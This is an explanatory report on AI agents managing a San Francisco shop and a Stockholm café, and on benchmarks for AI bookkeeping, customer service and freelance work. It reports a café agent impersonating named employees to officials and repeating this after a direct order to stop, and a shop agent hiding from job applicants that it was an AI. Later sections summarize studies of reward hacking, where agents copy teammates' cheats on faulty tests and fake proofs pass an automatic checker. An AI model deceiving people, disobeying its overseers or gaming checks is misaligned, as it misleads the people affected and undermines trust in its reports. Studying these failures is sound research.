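Lukas Petersson warned after the dismissal that developers are training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. That worry is reasonable for future models, but nearly all of Luna's mistakes came from being too lenient, and Petersson himself said a human boss would have acted much sooner. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), one employee called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and Luna "a damn near non-entity". That employee had found the dismissed colleague unreliable and was more concerned that the store was not making money. Ynetnews, by contrast, quotes workers who called reporting to an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting".

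### The café in Stockholm

The Andon Café opened in mid-April in Vasastan, a central district of Stockholm. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with just over $21,000. Petersson wrote in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm* that the company wanted to move the San Francisco experiment 9,000 kilometers east and "add European bureaucracy".

Mona handled the bureaucracy fairly well. It dealt with most of the regulations, arranged staff and suppliers, and opened the café within its budget. When it needed a barista, it posted the job, screened résumés, interviewed people by phone and made offers without help, according to Fortune (2026). The café also passed a Swedish labor inspection.

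Mona behaved worse with the alcohol licensing office. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to officials under the names of Andon Labs employees because it expected them to answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same thing under a different colleague's name. Its reasoning resembles Luna's with job applicants, since both agents expected people to treat an AI less favorably and hid that they were AIs. Mona went further by using real people's names without their consent and disobeying a direct order.

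Mona was also bad at ordering food. In its first week of stocking the café, it bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones, which are unsuitable for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona also bought 3,000 gloves and a lot of napkins, and it was unreliable at ordering bread.

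The bread is a more serious problem than the gloves. Gloves keep for years, but yesterday's bread is worth almost nothing, and a café without bread can't sell sandwiches. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many newspapers to buy. The seller should order enough to meet demand on a fraction of days equal to

cost of being one short / (cost of being one short + cost of having one left over).

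Suppose a roll costs $1, and a sandwich made with it earns $4 after paying for all the ingredients. Being one roll short costs the café $4 and having one left over costs $1, so it should order enough to meet demand on 80% of days. It will throw some bread away on most of those days. A few weeks of sales records and a short program are enough to apply the rule. Mona could presumably have written that program, but the rule also requires placing the order on time every day.

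The café was still open in mid-August. The Hustle's article from that month repeats sales figures from May, so it is hard to know whether Mona's ordering improved.

### Work that gets an answer and work that doesn't

Recruitment, paperwork and contact with suppliers, which consist mainly of exchanging messages, went best. The person at the other end wants the exchange to succeed, so the agent can make a small mistake and still get the right result. For example, an official sends back an incomplete form, and an applicant asks about pay if the agent hasn't mentioned it.

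Quantities and schedules have no such safeguard. A wholesaler fills an order for 3,000 gloves without questioning the quantity. Nobody writes to ask about an unstaffed shift either, so the first sign of the mistake is a locked door. The employees who could have caught the ordering errors usually saw them only after the goods had arrived.

Both agents also had a weak sense of what would sell or be useful in a particular place. Luna's shop is in a rich neighborhood with plenty of foot traffic, and its stock included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. These are reasonable choices for people who follow AI but strange ones to build a gift shop around. SFGate's reporter compared the stock to gifts for a joke Christmas exchange. An experienced shopkeeper would have walked along the street, looked at what people were carrying and asked the neighboring shops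 what sold. Luna couldn't do this itself, but it could have asked Felix to.

The clerks and baristas did the physical work and some of the managing. In an interview with the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted by Slashdot, Felix says that he almost seems to be running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist." He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back room because going there would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Felix still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

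Luna described its role very differently in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening in reply to skeptics on the discussion site Hacker News. It claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing the work schedule. It took problems such as a broken checkout tool to "the Board", its name for the people at Andon Labs. SFGate's reporter concluded in September that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision.

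Both accounts probably contain some truth, since Andon Labs had good reason to review a dismissal but little reason to check an order for greeting cards. Neither account is strong evidence, because Luna was defending itself against the charge that it was a stunt and the reporter saw the shop for only one afternoon. A log of which decisions people had approved or changed would settle the matter. According to Luna's post, someone on Hacker News had asked for one.

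### Would a human have gone broke too?

The table gives the main figures for the two businesses.

| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | $100,000 | Just over $21,000 |
| Early sales | About $2,000 by April 23 | Over $5,700 by mid-May |
| Early spending | About $15,000 on stock | Over $16,000 in total |
| Latest balance | $61,186 in August; about $60,000 in September | Under $5,000 in May |

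The café's early loss looks worse than it was because some of the money went on one-time set-up costs, such as equipment and initial supplies. If Mona spent $16,000 in all, at least $10,300 of that, or about 64%, would have to be set-up costs for sales to have covered the running costs. That is possible for a new café. But if the sales money went into the same account as the budget, Mona must have spent about $21,700 to bring the balance down to $5,000, and at least $16,000 of that would have to be set-up costs.

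The café's sales of $5,700 in roughly four weeks come to about $200 a day. If a barista costs $25 an hour including employer's taxes, that pays for one eight-hour shift a day, with nothing left for coffee or rent. The café still sold more than twice as much per day as Luna did, perhaps because people buy coffee every day and candles only now and then.

Good Morning America reported in late April that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock for the shop and sold $2,000 worth. The difference matches the loss of about $13,000 that Accounting Today reported at the time, so that figure seems to leave out rent and wages. But it also overstates the loss by giving unsold stock no value. If the shop sells goods for twice what it pays, it had used up $1,000 of its stock in about three weeks and had enough left for ten more months. A new shop has to fill its shelves, but it doesn't need that much stock.

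By August the balance had fallen by $38,814. Andon Labs probably pays the rent from a separate account, because five months' rent would be $37,500, which would leave too little for the mural, wages, model usage and stock. Stock alone had used up about a third of the $38,814 in the first weeks. With rent added, the experiment would have cost at least $76,000 over those five months. SFGate reports that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model alone.

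A human manager would have faced the same lease. The shop is open 56 hours a week, or about 243 hours a month, so one clerk at $22 an hour costs roughly $5,300 a month. Rent and wages together come to about $12,800. If the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, it needs around $25,700 in monthly sales to break even, or $106 for every hour it is open. In April it was selling at a rate of about $2,800 a month, so a replacement for Luna would have had to sell nine times as much to break even. An owner who worked the counter unpaid would not need the clerk, but would still need $15,000 in monthly sales, more than five times the April rate.

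Many human-run boutiques would fail under these conditions, so the loss alone is weak evidence about AI management. Felix told Axios that the backers would cover rent and operations for three years, which is more security than most new shops have. But Andon Labs chose the building before Luna decided what business to run, and a person spending their own money might never have signed this lease, or would have signed it only with a plan for selling $25,000 a month.

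Rent can also make visitors more expensive for a physical shop than for an online one. For $7,500, an online seller could buy about 2,800 clicks a month at the price that Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have paid in MMM-Bench. When *IEEE Spectrum* spoke to Felix, he had been at work for about an hour and two customers had come in. Neither bought anything, though both took free pins and stickers. If that hour was typical, the shop gets around 485 visitors a month and pays more than $15 in rent for each. Visitors to the shop should be more likely to buy than online ones because they can see and touch the goods, but to cover the rent, the shop would need to earn an average of more than $15 from each visitor after paying for the goods. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes a similar scene in April, with few customers and two employees who seemed to have nothing to do.

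Petersson blames the losses on Luna's lenient management and lack of business intuition. The leniency can't have mattered much. Even if each of the 17 late arrivals had kept the shop closed for 68 minutes, it would have lost about 19 hours of trading, or around $220 in sales at April's rate of roughly $11 an hour. Buying is a much better explanation, because Luna spent thousands of dollars on things few people wanted and then reordered some of them. A competent human buyer would probably have lost less, and might have moved the shop toward goods its neighbors buy. It is less likely that better buying alone would have increased sales ninefold.

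### Research or publicity

The founders respond that they never expected the shops to make money. Petersson told Good Morning America that they were not trying to prove that AI "should be running every single store". He said they wanted to see what current models can do and measure how they fail, so that developers can fix those failures in later versions. Andon Labs likewise describes the café as a controlled environment and not a commercial venture. Felix told Axios that the staff in San Francisco were "not pushing sales".

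Critics see the store as an advertisement. Barmann writes that it has no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up behind it, though he admits that his own coverage helps with that. Andon Market's website lists its appearances in The New York Times, USA Today and NBC News. Andon Labs has testing services and a platform to sell, so losing $40,000 on a shop that makes the front page of The New York Times may be cheap marketing. SFGate's reporter objected instead that nobody had set up the experiment in a way that could produce proper results.

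The project is both research and publicity, and it has produced some useful findings. Andon Labs reported that Luna hid from applicants that it was an AI, that Mona used its colleagues' names, and that the handbook disappeared from Luna's memory. A simulation probably wouldn't have produced any of these, because its designers would have had to think of an employee who goes out for snacks or an official who is slow to answer e-mail. The company's reports are limited as evidence, though, because the stories that get the most attention, such as those about exploding eggs, don't show how many of Mona's orders were ordinary.

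If the shops aren't meant to make a profit, as the founders say in their defense, their losses aren't strong evidence against AI managers, but their survival isn't evidence in favor of them either. Luna was told to make a profit, and it predicted in a post that the store would fail fast unless it became good at the actual business. Five months later the store was still open, but it had few customers and someone else was paying its rent.

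## Bookkeeping, customer service and producing the work sold

Luna and Mona had people who could step in when something went wrong. Established companies that use AI for bookkeeping, customer service or to produce the work they sell usually also have employees who check the output and take over difficult cases. An agent running a business alone would have to do both itself.

### How a small error grows in the accounts

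To close the books each month, a bookkeeper puts every transaction in the right account, checks the accounts against outside records such as bank statements, and settles the balances carried into the next month. In 2025, Penrose Labs, a research team in New York, tested language models on this work in AccountingBench, using a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. It compared the models' balances with a certified public accountant's. The strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant after the first month, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, but their results got worse over the year.

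Suppose, for example, that a company owes $200,000 on a loan and pays $2,700 a month, of which $1,000 is interest and $1,700 repays the debt. An agent records the whole payment as interest. The books agree with the bank statement, because $2,700 did leave the account, but they still show a debt of $200,000 when the company owes $198,300, an error of less than 1%. The next month, the agent looks up how it recorded the last payment and does the same again. After a year, the books overstate the debt by about $21,000, or nearly 12%, and understate the year's profit by the same amount. The agent would have found the mistake in the first month if it had thought to check the lender's statement.

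Other errors cancel out over the year but distort each month's profit. If the agent records a $12,000 annual insurance bill entirely in January, that month's profit is $11,000 too low, and the profit in each of the other eleven months is $1,000 too high. An agent that sets its advertising budget based on last month's profit would be using wrong figures all year.

An agent may also forget its earlier bookkeeping decisions. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) simulates a company that an agent has to keep solvent. The scaffold erases the agent's history every month and automatically shows it only its five most recent notes. The agent can search for older notes, but if it explained its treatment of a loan in a note six months ago, it has to remember that the note exists. Luna similarly needed a reminder about its own handbook.

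### Accounting tests in 2026

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks from ten invented companies, each at the end of a month. Mercor, a company that builds AI tests with professionals, developed the benchmark with the finance-software company Ramp. Accounting experts wrote and solved the tasks, and drew up an average of about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each. A typical task is to explain why two records disagree, or to calculate what the company owes but hasn't yet been billed for. The model has to find the relevant files itself.

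Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. On the later leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 61.8%. Fully correct answers were much rarer. Each model in the original study tried every task eight times, and none gave fully correct answers all eight times on more than 2.6% of the tasks. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model gave a fully correct answer in any attempt.

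The best models rarely had trouble using the software. Benchek and colleagues found that none of 74 failures by the top three models came from misusing a tool. Reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of each model's failures. In one case, Fable 5 treated a program director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted to a particular purpose.

In another failure, an agent checked its work but missed the main problem. A law firm had paid $23,500 to outside lawyers working on a client's case and recorded it as an ordinary expense instead of as money to recover later. The payment was therefore missing from both the firm's list of recoverable costs and the matching account. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the two, found that both showed zero, and concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment.

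These scores understate how well models do ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose companies whose tasks had proved hard for three strong models. Routine entries are easier. ERP News reports a software vendor's 2026 test in which models were over 90% accurate at classifying transactions and making journal entries, but much less accurate on more complex workflows. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) describes a later vendor test in which no model scored above 85%. DualEntry sells accounting software, but it still advises finance chiefs to use the models as assistants and not to hand bookkeeping over to them.

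Ordinary software can prevent some of the errors. *FinBalance* (2026) tests whether models can turn a set of business documents into accounting entries and a balance sheet. The best of six models produced an exactly correct balance sheet in 46% of cases. Some models chose the right accounts and amounts but added them up wrongly. When a program calculated the balance sheet and showed the model where its own version differed, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But smaller models then became 13 to 52 percentage points worse at spotting contradictions between documents. An agent should therefore leave the arithmetic to a program, but this won't help it notice that a payment is in the wrong account.

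Even a model that closed the books correctly 95% of the time would have only a 54% chance of getting through twelve months without an error, if errors in different months were independent. Human bookkeepers make mistakes too, but an owner or outside accountant usually finds some of them. An agent-run business needs a substitute for that review. It could regularly compare its debts, tax bills and customer balances with records kept by others. This would catch the loan error, though not necessarily the law firm's.

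### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has one of the best-known AI customer-service operations, an assistant based on OpenAI's models that it launched in early 2024. In its first month, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, according to a company announcement carried in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers got their problems solved in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

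The company also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours, while 700 people working 160 hours a month provide 112,000. Each person would have to handle nearly four chats at once. People can do that in text chat, and the 11 minutes may include waiting time, so the claim is plausible.

The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these figures. Customers often write again when their problems remain unsolved, so the fall suggests that the assistant was solving them. The share of chats that never reach a person is less reliable, because a company can raise it by making its staff hard to reach. This is one reason CX Today recommends measuring whether the customer got a good result. The equal satisfaction scores are also weaker evidence, because the assistant should have scored higher if it got most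 of the simple questions and staff got most of the disputes.

By mid-2024, Klarna's total workforce had shrunk from about 5,000 to 3,500, largely because it didn't replace people who left, according to Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026). In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had cut too many people and was hiring human agents again for premium support. Many headlines called the project a failure. Siemiatkowski disputed this, saying Klarna was giving AI more customer-service work, according to the headline of OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*.

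The later figures support him. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, 21% more than at launch. Klarna also kept human service for its most valued customers and began recruiting some of its users as agents who could log in when demand rose. So Klarna reversed its cuts to human staff but kept using AI.

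A small agent-run business couldn't simply copy this arrangement. At launch, people still handled about a third of Klarna's chats, or over a million a month. Those chats probably included many of the hardest ones, such as those from distressed or confused customers, whom CX Today advises passing quickly to a person. An agent with no human colleagues has to resolve these cases itself. It may also set its own refund policy, which is where Claudius lost money. An assistant in a large company can instead work within limits set by managers.

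Klarna can also measure small changes in quality because it has millions of conversations to compare. A shop with 50 chats a month couldn't tell whether a few extra complaints meant its agent had become worse. Still, most questions to a small online shop are presumably simple and about delivery, returns and payment, and Klarna's experience suggests that current agents can answer them well.

### Paid freelance projects

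An agent could also sell work it produces itself. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested this with 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI developed the benchmark. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

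The agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Human grading makes the benchmark slow and expensive to run, but the result is close to what a business needs to know.

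The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Part of this rise came from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent reviewed their work and sent it back for changes. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the setup, so most of the increase since then probably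 came from better models.

An agent working alone also has to know which of its projects are good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. It approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.25%, so at least roughly two-thirds of the work it approved was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen. A judge that didn't open the model would miss this, and a client might not notice until a builder tried to use the model.

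### Professional tasks

Scores are higher on office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or compiling a report on an insurance claim. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

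The first top score was 47%, according to Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons and tied another 14%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was then only 4%.

GDPval is easier than the Remote Labor Index, and the kind of work probably matters more than how detailed the instructions are. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, which language models do well, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of images, video and 3D design. Its projects also take people about four times as long on average. Windfall Trust suggests that GDPval is easier because its instructions are detailed, while real freelance briefs leave things out. This is at best part of the explanation, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to complete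 the project.

Newer models would probably score well above 74% on GDPval. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, which compares models with each other instead of with people. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 130 points higher than Fable 5, so on the usual scale it should win about 68% of their direct comparisons. On Mercor's APEX-Agents, which tests models on banking, consulting and law tasks, the top score was 30% in February and is 75.5% on the current version of the test.

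Results are less impressive when an employer applies its own standards. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. A manager may be glad to correct a draft that is two-thirds right, but clients who have paid for finished work will want a refund if they receive a draft like that.

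### From a set task to a paid job

In all these tests, someone has already done much of the work of running a business. Freelancers in the Remote Labor Index first had to find the client, win the job, agree on a price and work out what the client wanted. Those recruited by Mazeika and colleagues had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, which gave them a record that new clients could see and that a new agent lacks. Nobody answered Saul's offers to repair web pages, so the quality of its repairs made no difference.

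Deciding what a job involves can be as hard as doing it. A client who asks for "a modern logo" may have a particular style in mind, and a good designer asks before starting. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, and Benchek and colleagues left out accounting tasks that required asking a person anything. Both choices make grading fairer, but they let an agent score well without showing that it asks questions when it needs to. Brand and Burnham conclude that if agents scored high on such tests, professionals would spend more time delegating and checking work, but the scores would not show that AI can do whole jobs.

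After delivery, a client may ask for changes or refuse to pay. The success rates at each stage multiply. Suppose an agent wins one job for every 20 offers, understands the client correctly 80% of the time, and then does acceptable work 41% of the time. It would have to send about 61 offers for each job that ends with a satisfied client. Doubling either the share of offers that win a job or the share of work that is acceptable would halve that number.

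A standard product avoids some of these steps. The builders who bought energy-code reports from Fable's online business wanted much the same thing, so the agent could define the job once and sell it repeatedly. Standard products probably suit agents better than custom design, at least until agents get better at working out what individual clients want.

### Assisted and unattended performance

A success rate that is valuable to a company with human staff can be ruinous for an agent working alone. Suppose a design firm has Fable 5.2 attempt every project first. The firm spends $150 on each attempt, the limit the Center for AI Safety set for Fable 5, and pays a person $30 to check the result. When the work isn't good enough, a freelancer does the project at the normal price. With a 41.3% success rate, the expected cost of an average project falls from $633 to about $551.

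The firm saves money only on projects that would normally cost more than about $436. On the median project of $200, it would spend $297, so it should hire the freelancer directly. These figures depend on the model succeeding as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. This assumption is reasonable because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer.

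An agent working alone has neither the reviewer nor the freelancer. About 59 of every 100 clients would reject its work, and their refunds and bad reviews would soon make it hard to find new clients. The agent could turn down projects it expects to do badly, but that requires the same judgment as checking its own work. Patwardhan and colleagues likewise base their estimates of cost savings on models working with human oversight.

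The next table compares the functions. Its last column separates help during the work from grading afterward. Grading doesn't improve the agent's score, but it provides a judgment that an unattended business would have to make itself.

| Function | Speed of feedback | Cost of an error | Ease of checking | Human review behind the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording transactions | Immediate if the totals disagree; months if the account is wrong | Usually small at first, but can grow every month | Easy for cash and totals; harder for the choice of account | Vendors' tests compared answers with known solutions |
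| Closing the month's books | Weeks to months | Wrong tax bills and decisions based on false profits | Hard without knowing the business | No help during APEX-Accounting tasks; experts wrote the solutions |
| Answering routine customer questions | Minutes to days | A repeat inquiry, a refund or a lost customer | Fairly easy with many chats; hard with few | Klarna's staff handled about a third of chats at launch |
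| Handling disputes and distressed customers | Days to weeks | A lost customer or a legal complaint | Hard, because each case differs | Klarna keeps human agents; it gives no separate result for AI |
| Producing freelance projects | When the client opens or uses the files | The whole fee and a bad review | Hard; often requires professional software | No help during the work; people judged every project |
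| Producing professional documents | Hours to weeks | From a quick correction to a lost client | Moderate for an expert; hard for anyone else | Experts judged GDPval results; its savings estimates assume oversight |

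## Why the same errors recur and what reduces them

An agent with no reviewer has to catch its own mistakes, but the agents in these experiments often repeated the same kinds of mistakes after they had the information to avoid them. Claudius was offering discounts again within days of announcing it would stop, and Luna kept reordering goods that didn't sell. Controlled tests from 2025 and 2026 help explain why, although most use tasks far simpler than running a shop.

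### Lost facts and false ones

The weights a language model learns in training stay fixed while it works, so anything it knows about a particular business has to be in its context window. According to Andon Labs, a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens during a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2, while the scaffold keeps only about 69,000 tokens of history. At any moment, the context window holds roughly a thousandth of the agent's own output. Older text drops out even if it contains the terms of a deal that is still in effect.

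An agent can also lose track of a fact that is still in its context window. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one at a time, all of which fit in the window. The model had to count the records, add two numbers on each, and flag any record whose code it had already seen. In the second half of the ledger, it missed 4% of the repeats that came at most 40 records after the original, but 17.5% of those that came 150 or 300 records later. Across 20 runs, it also flagged 39 new records as repeats in the second half, compared with one in the first. In bookkeeping, missing repeated invoices would lead to paying some bills twice, and mistaking new invoices for repeats would leave others unpaid. Larger versions of the model made fewer of these errors.

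False facts can persist. In another experiment, Serval changed the model's running count to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never returned to the right one.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found that mistakes also make further mistakes more likely. The researchers gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history was entirely correct, so length alone reduced it too. Larger models were just as susceptible to errors in their own history.

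Sinha and colleagues suspect that mistakes lead to more mistakes because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a page of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. This may also explain why an agent in the early Vending-Bench runs sent one legal threat over a delivery and then sent one every day. But in Sinha and colleagues' test, earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before they answer (often called thinking models). Most current business agents run on such models.

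### Notes, approval and experience

An agent's notes help only if it rereads them and acts on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Luna failed to reread theirs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that even a note in the right place may have no effect.

Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the problem. An agent could pass only by writing code that its instructions forbade, which Vaid counts as cheating. Many of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which is unrelated to the shop's agent. In the team experiments, every agent could open a shared file of its teammates' earlier submissions.

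In one experiment, an honest agent left a note above its code in the shared file explaining why it had stopped. The note made almost no difference: 78 of 84 agents still copied a teammate's cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without it. Those agents had presumably opened the file, so they probably saw the note and gave it little weight. In a separate experiment, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84. The chat warning named both the faulty test and the rule, which may have contributed to the difference.

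Vaid's results are also relevant to eagerness to please. When the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it, although the instructions prohibited cheating in both cases. The agents seem to have treated this description of the acceptance criteria as permission to cheat. A customer who thanks an agent for a discount sends a similar signal, though Vaid did not test interactions with customers.

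An agent keeps what it learns only in its text, whereas a shopkeeper who loses money on a batch of metal cubes will remember it the next time. Vaid showed some agents an accepted cheat and then gave them a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. The notes carried over little of this bad lesson, but useful lessons would probably fade in the same way. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a task with practice, while the models they tested made more errors as the task went on.

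### How one agent's cheating spreads

A business with several agents has another problem, because the agents read one another's work. The table gives the main results from Vaid's study. These results come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
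| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Seeing an example of cheating that had been accepted showed the agents how to cheat and suggested that cheating was allowed. About a third still cheated when a reviewer had rejected the example, so knowing the method was enough for many of them.

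Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and nothing was marked as accepted. After Vaid planted a single cheater, 11% of the agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

Cheating also spread among agents at Google DeepMind, although nobody had planted a cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements. One of them found that if it redefined the symbols in a theorem, the automatic checker would accept a trivial proof. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques and found the fake proofs. According to the technology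 site tbreak, the group "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected, and some audited the fakes or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the others.

A shop's sales history could work like the library. If it shows that an agent sold goods below cost and the sale went through, the next agent to read it has a precedent. Nobody seems to have tested this in a business. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

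Not every model copies its teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had already been accepted. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but none removed it. An agent that behaved this way wouldn't spread a colleague's bad discount policy, but it might leave the policy in place. Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

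### The chance of a year without a serious error

Even a reliable agent makes many decisions in a year. Suppose it has the same probability *e* each day of making a serious error that nobody corrects, and that the days are independent. The probability of a clean year is then

(1 − *e*)^365.

Sinha and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate the longest task a model can complete with a given chance of success. If *s* is the required success rate, that length in days is ln(*s*) / ln(1 − *e*). The last column of the table uses *s* = 50%.

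| Daily chance of a serious uncorrected error | Clean month (30 days) | Clean year | Days until the chance of a clean record falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | Almost 0% | 14 |
| 1% | 74% | 3% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 69% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 96% | 6,931 |

An agent with a 1% daily error rate would therefore look good in a month-long trial but almost certainly fail over a year. The table also shows that an agent that is right on 99.9% of days lasts ten times as long as one that is right on 99%, so small improvements in reliability matter a lot.

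Sinha and colleagues make clear that the formula rests on two simplifying assumptions. One is that the error rate stays constant, which is probably too generous to a model whose mistakes lead to more mistakes. The other is that a single error ruins everything, which is much too harsh for a business. A shop can return goods, correct a price or apologize to a customer. For most errors, the expected loss is a better measure:

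expected yearly loss = errors per year × share not caught in time × cost of each one.

Suppose an agent orders the wrong quantity on 5% of days, or about 18 times a year. It notices half of these errors in time to cancel the order, and each of the others costs $40, so the expected loss is $365 a year. The agent has only about one chance in 10,000 of getting through the year without an uncorrected ordering error, but most shops could afford that loss. Now suppose that on one day in a thousand it also signs a $5,000 contract that it can't cancel. The expected loss from these contracts is $1,825 a year, five times as much, although the agent will probably get through the year without signing one.

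The average also doesn't show the risk of ruin. If the shop has $1,000 in the bank, one such contract ends the business, and the chance of signing at least one in a year is 31%. The clean-year formula is the right one for errors that can end the business.

CEO-Bench provides a rough estimate of how often agents fail completely. In 25 of its 48 runs, the simulated company went bankrupt within 500 days. If the risk of bankruptcy were constant, it would be about 0.15% a day, and 58% of the companies would survive a year. However, the models differed greatly, and a long series of poor investments can bankrupt a company without any single serious error.

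### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

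A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, or just over six doublings from 27 hours. These figures don't support the conclusion that agents will be able to manage a business for a year by the autumn of 2028.

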